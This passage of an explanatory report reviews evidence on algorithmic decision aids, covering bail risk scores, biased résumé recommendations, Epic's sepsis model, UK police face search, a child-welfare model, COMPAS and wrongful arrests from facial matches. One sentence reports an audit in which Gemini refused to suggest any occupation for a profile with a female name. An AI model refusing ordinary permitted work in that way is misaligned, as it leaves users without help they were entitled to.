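The unknown q cancels out, and the other values are in court records. The number of released people who caused trouble is also on record, so the researchers can compare both kinds of mistake.

The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, about 40% of all the cases enrolled. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often commissioners were wrong. Commissioners still departed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when they could see it, compared with about 30% when they could not.

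The team then estimated what would have happened if the recommendation alone had decided the cases. No case in the trial was decided that way, so the data give only a range, but the whole range pointed to more unnecessary bail, particularly for defendants who were not white. The better arrangement depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the commissioners alone did better than the score alone if an unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was clearly better.

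They also prompted Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the same information that goes into the PSA. It too would have imposed bail unnecessarily far more often than the commissioners did. Writing the prompt takes a few minutes, and the model's fluent explanations of its decisions would not have revealed the problem.

*The same score with different judges*

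A second trial shows how much the results depend on the people who receive the advice. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The recommendations were more lenient than the Utah judges, whereas in Dane County they had been harsher than the commissioners. Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but the judges and the rules for turning scores into recommendations differ from place to place.

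Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends partly on how much harm one thinks bail does. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the score generally grew stronger as they assumed more harm from bail, though for some values they could not tell which arrangement was better. They also object to risk scores in general, because a score estimates what a person will do if the court does nothing. It therefore cannot distinguish between someone bail would deter, someone who will reoffend either way, and someone bail would make more likely to offend. They propose an alternative that would account for what happens under each decision, but they have not built one.

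Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that the wording of the advice matters as well as the prediction behind it. She studied a natural experiment, in which events outside her control meant that bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation that fits her results is that judges have less to fear from a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. If so, officials might defer to a model without believing it is right.

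### Résumé screening with biased recommendations

Employers often respond to concerns about biased hiring software by saying that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants from biased software only if the reviewers notice the bias and correct for it.

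Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether they do. They recruited 528 people online, who read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and was included to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

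Each participant did the task four times, first without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The recommendations were simulated. For the moderate level, the researchers copied the bias they had measured in three real language models that rank résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

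| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups alike when they had no advice, but when the advice was moderately biased they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. An employer would find this automation bias hard to detect, because the reviewers are not obviously careless and each choice looks reasonable by itself. Lead author Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results are, if anything, more worrying than that, since participants also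 followed most of the severe bias. In some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who rated them as poor.

However, the design made it easy to defer to the software. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing in quality by following the advice, and the software never recommended the unsuitable one. The experiment therefore shows that people use biased advice to break a tie, but not that they would choose a weak candidate over a strong one on a model's advice. This limit may matter little for discrimination, since an employer that breaks every tie in favour of white men is still discriminating. The researchers also had to discard some trials because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 to analyse.

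Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before screening the résumés. They made less stereotyped choices, with shifts of about 13%. No individual comparison was statistically significant, so it is too early for employers to rely on such tests as a remedy.

Other experiments have found benefits from AI in hiring. In two experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen using information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. An interview reveals things that a résumé does not, so the AI may explain only part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to ask what a tool adds to a particular decision before assuming that it will mislead people.

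### How a model passes its test and fails in use

A standard test gives a model a complete question and checks its answer, but in use a person has to supply the question, understand the answer and act on it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, measured the difference this makes in medicine. They gave language models written descriptions of medical situations, and asked members of the public to work through the same ones with a model's help. The models alone usually named a relevant condition. People using them did so much less often, and did no better than a comparison group that relied on whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Users left out details the model needed, and sometimes passed over its correct suggestions.

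Losses of this kind multiply. Suppose a model names the right condition for 95% of complete descriptions and never for incomplete ones. If 70% of users describe their symptoms completely, and 60% of those who receive the right suggestion act on it, then the share who end up with the right answer is

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 40%

These invented figures show why a better model may not help much. Raising the first number, the only one the developer's test measures, from 95% to 100% would add only two percentage points, while teaching the system to ask about missing symptoms could add far more.

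The bail and loan experiments fit the same pattern, but their weak points differed. In the loan experiment, people understood the prediction but weighed it differently. In the Dane County bail experiment, officials responded to the score, but it sorted people poorly and their bail decisions had little effect on behaviour.

A model can also fail because the people it judges have changed what they send it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated a shortlist in which a language model chose four applicants out of ten. When DeepSeek-V3 chose, applicants who had used the same model to write their résumés were over-represented across occupations compared with those who had written their own. An employer might have carefully tested its screening tool on résumés that people wrote themselves, but once applicants start using chatbots, the tool's ranking depends partly on which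 chatbot they picked.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (October 2026) found a similar preference, unrelated to the candidate's quality. It also found that these preferences shift when developers update the models, so an employer that checked its tool last year would have to check again. The study does not conclude that AI screening is worse than human screening overall, since some tools may reduce other kinds of bias.

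### Participants, professionals and newer models

Random assignment gives good evidence that the score or the recommendation caused the change, but less evidence about whether other people would react the same way. The participants in the loan and résumé experiments were mostly not professionals. They spent less than half an hour on the task, and no one lost a home or a job because of their choices. A caseworker in a benefits office sees hundreds of files, has colleagues to ask and may have to defend a decision on appeal.

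Green and Chen accept that their results do not describe experts at work, but give reasons to take the results seriously. Judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people. In one experiment, 340 judges passed hypothetical sentences, and seeing a risk score made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a wealthy one. Some studies find that experts override some of a model's bad predictions, while others find that they make worse use of good predictions than lay people do. In the résumé experiment, people with hiring experience were no more resistant to the bias than others, although this comes from an exploratory analysis and few participants were likely to have been recruiters.

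The Dane County commissioners, who were professionals, rejected a quarter of the recommendations they received, far more than the résumé results would suggest. But their profession may not be the reason, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. The commissioners had a hearing to go on as well as a score, and their cases were not ties. Even a field trial measures only the officials who took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to a score, and examined how these differences affect a trial's estimate.

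The age of the models matters more for some findings than for others. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are old, and a current model might set bail or rank résumés quite differently. Even models of the same generation can differ sharply. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit of four models in which one, Gemini, refused to suggest any occupation for a profile with a female name. The résumé experiment, however, used simulated recommendations, so its findings about people do not depend on any particular model. If a new model is as biased as those recommendations were, there is little reason to think reviewers will resist the bias better than they did in 2025. An employer can find out whether a model has such a bias only by testing it.

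Field trials with real officials would answer more questions, but they are slow. Dane County began assigning cases in 2017, followed the defendants for two years after the last case was assigned, and received its final report in January 2024. The results were still useful then because the PSA is a fixed formula with nine inputs. A company that sells a system built on a language model may replace the model several times during a trial that long.

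## Measurements of systems already in use

Researchers can also study a system without a trial, by examining the records of an organisation that already uses it. Because nobody assigns cases at random, such a study usually cannot show what staff would have decided without the system. But it can cover hundreds of thousands of real people and show whether a score means what its users think.

### A cost forecast used to find patients in need

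US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex health needs, and many use commercial software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients who had received the same risk score from one widely used product. The Black patients were considerably sicker, whereas the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need.

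The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost rather than how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score could still forecast spending on both groups well, and it might be adequate for an insurer planning next year's budget.

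Staff judged need by a cost score, but the fault probably lay in the product's design rather than in misuse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* describes the approach as typical of the whole industry, so the health systems were probably using the product as its sellers expected. The disparity alone cannot show whether the cause was design or misuse, because the figures would be the same if a company had sold the score only for budgeting and a hospital had ignored the label. An investigator also needs to know what the company built and tested the score to do.

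### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that regularly scores every patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

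The best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much lower than the company had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

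Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

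Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It beat the old version at every site, but its results varied a lot:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
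|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37, which was meant to miss 40% of cases, would miss more at Michigan. The model did best where more patients already had sepsis when they reached the emergency department. It did worse at specialist centres, where patients have more complex conditions and sepsis often develops later. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with different rates of sepsis.

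These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the AUC in two ways for 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. The first used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any false alarms earlier in the stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The second compared the recent scores at each hour with whether sepsis followed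 within eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

The Boston hospitals used the untuned version, which may partly explain the low result. When Wong and colleagues assessed every score at their four sites, the AUC for predicting sepsis within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86.

Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

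### The UK police's face search

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of these searches at around 25,000 a month. It says that matches are intended to be used as intelligence, not evidence, so a trained operator and an investigator must both review each match and look for other evidence before they act.

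The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec's facial recognition algorithm for the Home Office. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory's researchers searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match in those searches was wrong.

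The algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the police choose the threshold above which a search returns a match. The table gives the share of searches that found a volunteer who was in the database, followed by the false positive rates for volunteers who were not:

| Threshold | Found the right person | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
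|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

How unequal the rates look depends on the measure. The rate for Black volunteers is more than 100 times the rate for white volunteers at 0.80 and about four times at 0.70, but the gap between them grows from about 5 percentage points to about 39. The white rate at 0.80 probably comes from a single volunteer, so the exact ratio there means little, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

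Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created another disparity. At that setting, the search found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

A false positive harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the doorbell picture. Who is wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police are looking for, so the laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. White men made up 69% of arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, would be 29% of the people wrongly returned as the best match. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but would be 27% of those wrongly returned, and Black women made up 1% but would be 9%.

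#### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council accepted in its documents that the change greatly reduced the bias. Its lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted the bias.

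Some of the leads missing after the fall from 56% to 14% would have been false, so the fall does not show how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lowered the rate of correct matches by only eight percentage points. The police probably lost more than that, because most of the volunteers' photographs were of good quality, while a real picture may be dark or blurred. The police could estimate the loss by following up a sample of the leads that only the lower threshold produces.

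The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the search at its operational setting finds more than 99% of people in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differ sharply.

The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the search. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some officers had searched with blurred images or pictures of several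 faces, and in a small number of cases they had relied too heavily on the result. The bias was a fault in the algorithm that varied with the chosen threshold, whereas treating a match as evidence departs from the intended use. The two faults compound each other, because investigators who treat a match as evidence are less likely to question a biased one.

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match.

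### A child-welfare alert in Latin America

A government in Latin America uses a model to find children whose rights are at risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit of the model that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020. They keep the country's name confidential. The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records. Each month, local childhood offices in pilot areas receive a priority list, with alerts for the top 5% of scores.

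The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, not whether someone is violating the child's rights. The developers tested five possible outcomes to predict and chose this one because the model could predict it best. But many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The score therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases.

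The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, which a caseworker could easily read as "94% accurate". At the threshold for alerts, the model identified 73% of the children who were later separated, so it missed about one in four. Only about 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme, which makes the alerts less informative still. If the audit's rates hold for the whole population, then among 10,000 children:

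- About 30 enter the programme, and the model flags 22 of them.
- The model flags 500 children in all, so about 478 of them are not separated from their families.
- A model that flagged nobody would be right about 9,970 children, or 99.7%.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the rarity of separation inflated the AUC. Rarity alone does not raise an AUC, which compares children who were separated with children who were not, regardless of the size of each group. But the AUC can still be high because most children are plainly at low risk, and it is easy to rank a child in serious trouble above them. Deciding which of several troubled families to visit first is much harder, and a single AUC for all children is a poor measure of how well a model does that.

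The model was least equipped to assess some of the children who may need help most. It scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents every month, but the developers excluded both groups when they trained and tested it. Migrant children are probably under-represented in the records because they often lack a national identity number. The model rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, possibly because the state knows less about foreign children.

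The model predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for others, even though its developers had excluded Indigenous status from it. The exclusion also made the disparity harder to monitor. Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and the auditors concluded that, in practice, the model detected poverty. This pattern alone does not prove bias, since poverty may go along with real danger to children. It is more worrying here because the outcome the model was trained to predict, like arrest records, may partly reflect where officials chose to look.

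Eticas recommended telling caseworkers about the 73% and recording migrant and indigenous status for evaluation only. It delivered the report in March 2020, but the bodies that commissioned the audit never published it. The auditors don't know whether anyone acted on the recommendations and assume the system is still scoring children.

### Access to systems and results

Owners of AI systems can often prevent studies of them or keep the results secret. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They have an interest in showing a shortage, because their organisation sells audits and they want funders to require them. But others can check their count, which is not true of the anonymous child-welfare audit.

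Permission affects what outside auditors can examine and publish. The Inter-American Development Bank allowed Eticas to publish an audit of Robot Laura, an alert system in Brazilian hospitals. The audit found that, among patients aged 18 to 39, warnings were correct for 68% of men but only 39% of women. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access, so it published its method instead. Technical examination of Buenos Aires's facial recognition system required a court order.

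Even a government that commissions a test may be slow to share the results. UK ministers knew about the bias in the police facial recognition search from October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard of the bias only in late November 2025.

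The sepsis researchers did not depend on the vendor in the same way, because hospitals hold both the scores and the patients' records. A benefits office could likewise test a score it bought, even if the company kept the model's workings secret.

The published studies are not a random sample of systems in use. They may understate problems if owners who expect bad results refuse access, or overstate them if researchers choose systems they already suspect.

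### Outcomes known only for people who were checked

Even with full access, researchers can only compare a score with outcomes that somebody recorded. An organisation often learns the truth only about people it investigates or treats, and the score may influence whom it chooses. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed would count as a correct prediction of no sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, and so make the alert count as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. In Boston, doctors did not see the model's scores, so the scores could not influence their decisions, but cases the doctors missed could still go unrecorded.

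A benefits office that reviews only the files a model flags cannot tell how many mistakes the model misses. Suppose the model flags 114 of 1,000 files, and the office finds mistakes in 16 of them. The office knows that 14% of the flags were right, but not how many of the other 886 files contain mistakes. If 4 do, the model flagged 80% of all files with mistakes, but if 64 do, it flagged only 20%.

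The remedy is to review some unflagged files at random, but a small sample may give false comfort. If the office checks n files and finds no mistakes, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of mistakes at about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 therefore still allows a rate of 1%, or about 9 mistakes in every 886 unflagged files. The share of mistakes that the score catches could then be as low as

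16 / (16 + 9) = 64%

To compare migrants with settled residents, the office would need a sample of this size from each group. It would also have to spend staff time on files that nobody has reason to suspect, even though it bought the score because it had too few reviewers.

Researchers can count every false match and every miss if they test a system on people whose identities they already know, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its volunteers. The police cannot do this in a real investigation. But the volunteers' photographs were clearer than many that the police use, and the test did not include the officers who decide what to do with a match.

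## Court cases, inquiries and investigations

Lawsuits and official inquiries often record who chose to rely on a model, because lawyers and investigators can demand documents and question officials under oath. Audits and experiments seldom record this, though they can measure how often a model is wrong. MacLaren and Yeung, in *The Uses of a Use Case Analysis*, argue that real cases help to distinguish rights violations caused by poor design from those caused by poor deployment.

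Court cases cannot show how common violations are, because people don't sue over models that worked, and those harmed by a model may never learn that it was used. Those who do find out may not be able to afford a lawyer. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications*, by MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, cites the cost, expertise and burden of going to court as obstacles.

The documents also differ in how much they prove. A complaint gives one side's account. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit has usually decided only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, and a settlement may leave the facts undecided.

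### COMPAS at a sentencing hearing

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The tool rates three risks of reoffending from one to ten, and a separate part identifies needs such as housing or drug treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted it statewide in 2012.

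A COMPAS score describes a group of similar people rather than the person in court. Someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. That may be good enough for a probation officer deciding whom to offer a programme, but at a sentencing hearing the same score can contribute to a sentence of years in prison.

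Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The department's report to the judge included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

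The prosecutor nevertheless listed Loomis's high COMPAS scores among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools. The two consecutive sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

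In the Loomis case, the department put a COMPAS treatment score into a sentencing report, the prosecutor argued from it, and the judge cited it despite having read the warning about its use. By then, several states had passed laws that gave sentencing judges risk assessments, and Kentucky requires judges to consider them. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* notes that the tool's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. But the company's announcement of the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is headed "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

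Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool took his sex into account. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

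All seven justices rejected the appeal, but they put limits on the use of the scores:

- A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- A judge may consider a score when deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor.
- The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.
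- Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies suggest bias against minorities, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not make it for sentencing.

The first two limits are hard to separate. If a judge decides that a person cannot live safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that influences that decision also influences whether the person is imprisoned. The judge in Loomis's case had used the score in roughly this way.

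It is also uncertain whether the score affected Loomis's sentence. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given it "little or no weight". Loomis's own lawyer said he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not seem to notice how a score had changed their decisions, and a judge may not notice either. The case is strong evidence that officials used the tool outside its intended purpose, but much weaker evidence that this lengthened a sentence.

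No assessment had tested COMPAS for use in sentencing. A study in New York had found that it predicted reoffending satisfactorily. In California, reviewers could not recommend it for use on individuals in 2007. A later study found that its scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard of accuracy but its scale for violence did not. Wisconsin had not yet done its own study of the tool's accuracy. Even a good result would not have shown that COMPAS was suitable for sentencing, because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending cannot measure how much punishment a person deserves. The justices called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

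The mismatch was therefore the main problem in the Loomis case, but a secret formula and possible racial bias could also harm people under supervision.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

US police rules commonly treat a facial-recognition match as a lead that an investigator must check before acting on it. A policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds police need for an arrest. The St. Louis policy calls the results "nonscientific" and forbids officers to base any decision on them alone.

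The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that many officers do not check facial recognition matches. Among 23 police departments with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence against them, in most cases contrary to their own rules. One police report described an unchecked result as a "100% match". The newspaper also identified eight people police had wrongly arrested. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports the newspaper's findings that police did not check alibis in six of the eight cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical features in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

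#### How a lead became a case against Christopher Gatlin

After two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, a detective ran a still from a blurry video through a program that searched local mug shots. A hood and a surgical mask partly hid the attacker's face. The user manual specified high-quality images, but the program still processed this one and returned several names. Police chose Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent link to the scene.

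Officers then took six photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective encouraged him to imagine the faces in a stocking cap, and the victim changed his choice to Gatlin. The police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched a recording of the photo session and excluded the identification. A lawyer asked the lead detective whether he thought these steps were a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and Gatlin has since sued.

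Even a properly run photo session would have been a poor check. The software looks for people who resemble the attacker, so an innocent person it finds is likely to fool a witness as well, as the psychologist Gary Wells told the newspaper. Suppose 30% of the people police find this way are guilty, and a witness picks out a guilty person 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person only 10% of the time, then a positive identification raises the chance of guilt to

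(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

If the innocent person is a close look-alike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the chance is only

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 36%

The figures are invented, but they show how a department could follow its corroboration rule and learn almost nothing. Bank records, phone locations and fingerprints are better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

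#### Who let it happen

Usually, several people besides the detective could have stopped the arrest. The prosecutor responsible for Florence, Kentucky, told The Washington Post that he trusted officers to use common sense in identifying suspects, including those found with AI. Police there had arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, and one of those people pleaded guilty to theft.

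Judges who sign arrest warrants may not know how weak the evidence is. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that an application for a warrant to arrest a man accused of trying to lure a child did not mention that the image was poor, or that licence-plate data suggested his vehicles had been outside the county at the time. If so, the judge could not have applied the rule that a match is only a lead.

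The caveat that a facial recognition match is tentative can also be lost when one organisation passes the match to another. The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, quotes a memo from a bank's fraud investigator to a detective. A response to an alert had "suggested" Kimberlee Williams based on facial recognition. The bank compared photographs, and the investigator told the detective that this had "resulted in the identification of Williams".

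Angela Lipps describes a similar sequence of events in her lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota. According to her complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card through facial recognition software. The software linked it to Lipps's social media picture. A Fargo detective, who had not run the search himself, then requested a warrant for her arrest. Lipps lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

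Police arrested her in July 2025, and she was in jail until Christmas Eve. She was first held in Tennessee while the authorities there dealt with unrelated alleged probation violations. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She says she lost her home and car. Fargo's former police chief admitted in March 2026 that there had been "investigative errors" and that officers should not have used the facial-recognition tool. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the $10 million lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

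#### What courts have decided

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against arrest without probable cause. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky applied it to an arrest over a face recognition match, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective in Florence for wrongful arrest. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss the case or to give the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what he did.

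Earlier cases mostly ended in settlements. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant. Woodbridge, New Jersey, paid Nijeer Parks the same amount without admitting fault, although fingerprints and DNA from the scene had pointed to someone else. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes lawyers for a man named Killinger, who say the officer who arrested him in Reno, Nevada, took full responsibility under oath in January 2026. They say the officer accepted that such an arrest needs corroboration and that he had none.

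An Ohio judge suppressed evidence in a case where a detective had not disclosed using facial recognition. An appeals court reversed that order in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

#### The software's share of the blame

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* places the fault with the police. One of the eight cases fits this view. The software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a Miami bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau was a customer cashing a legitimate cheque. Checking the time of the transaction would have prevented his arrest.

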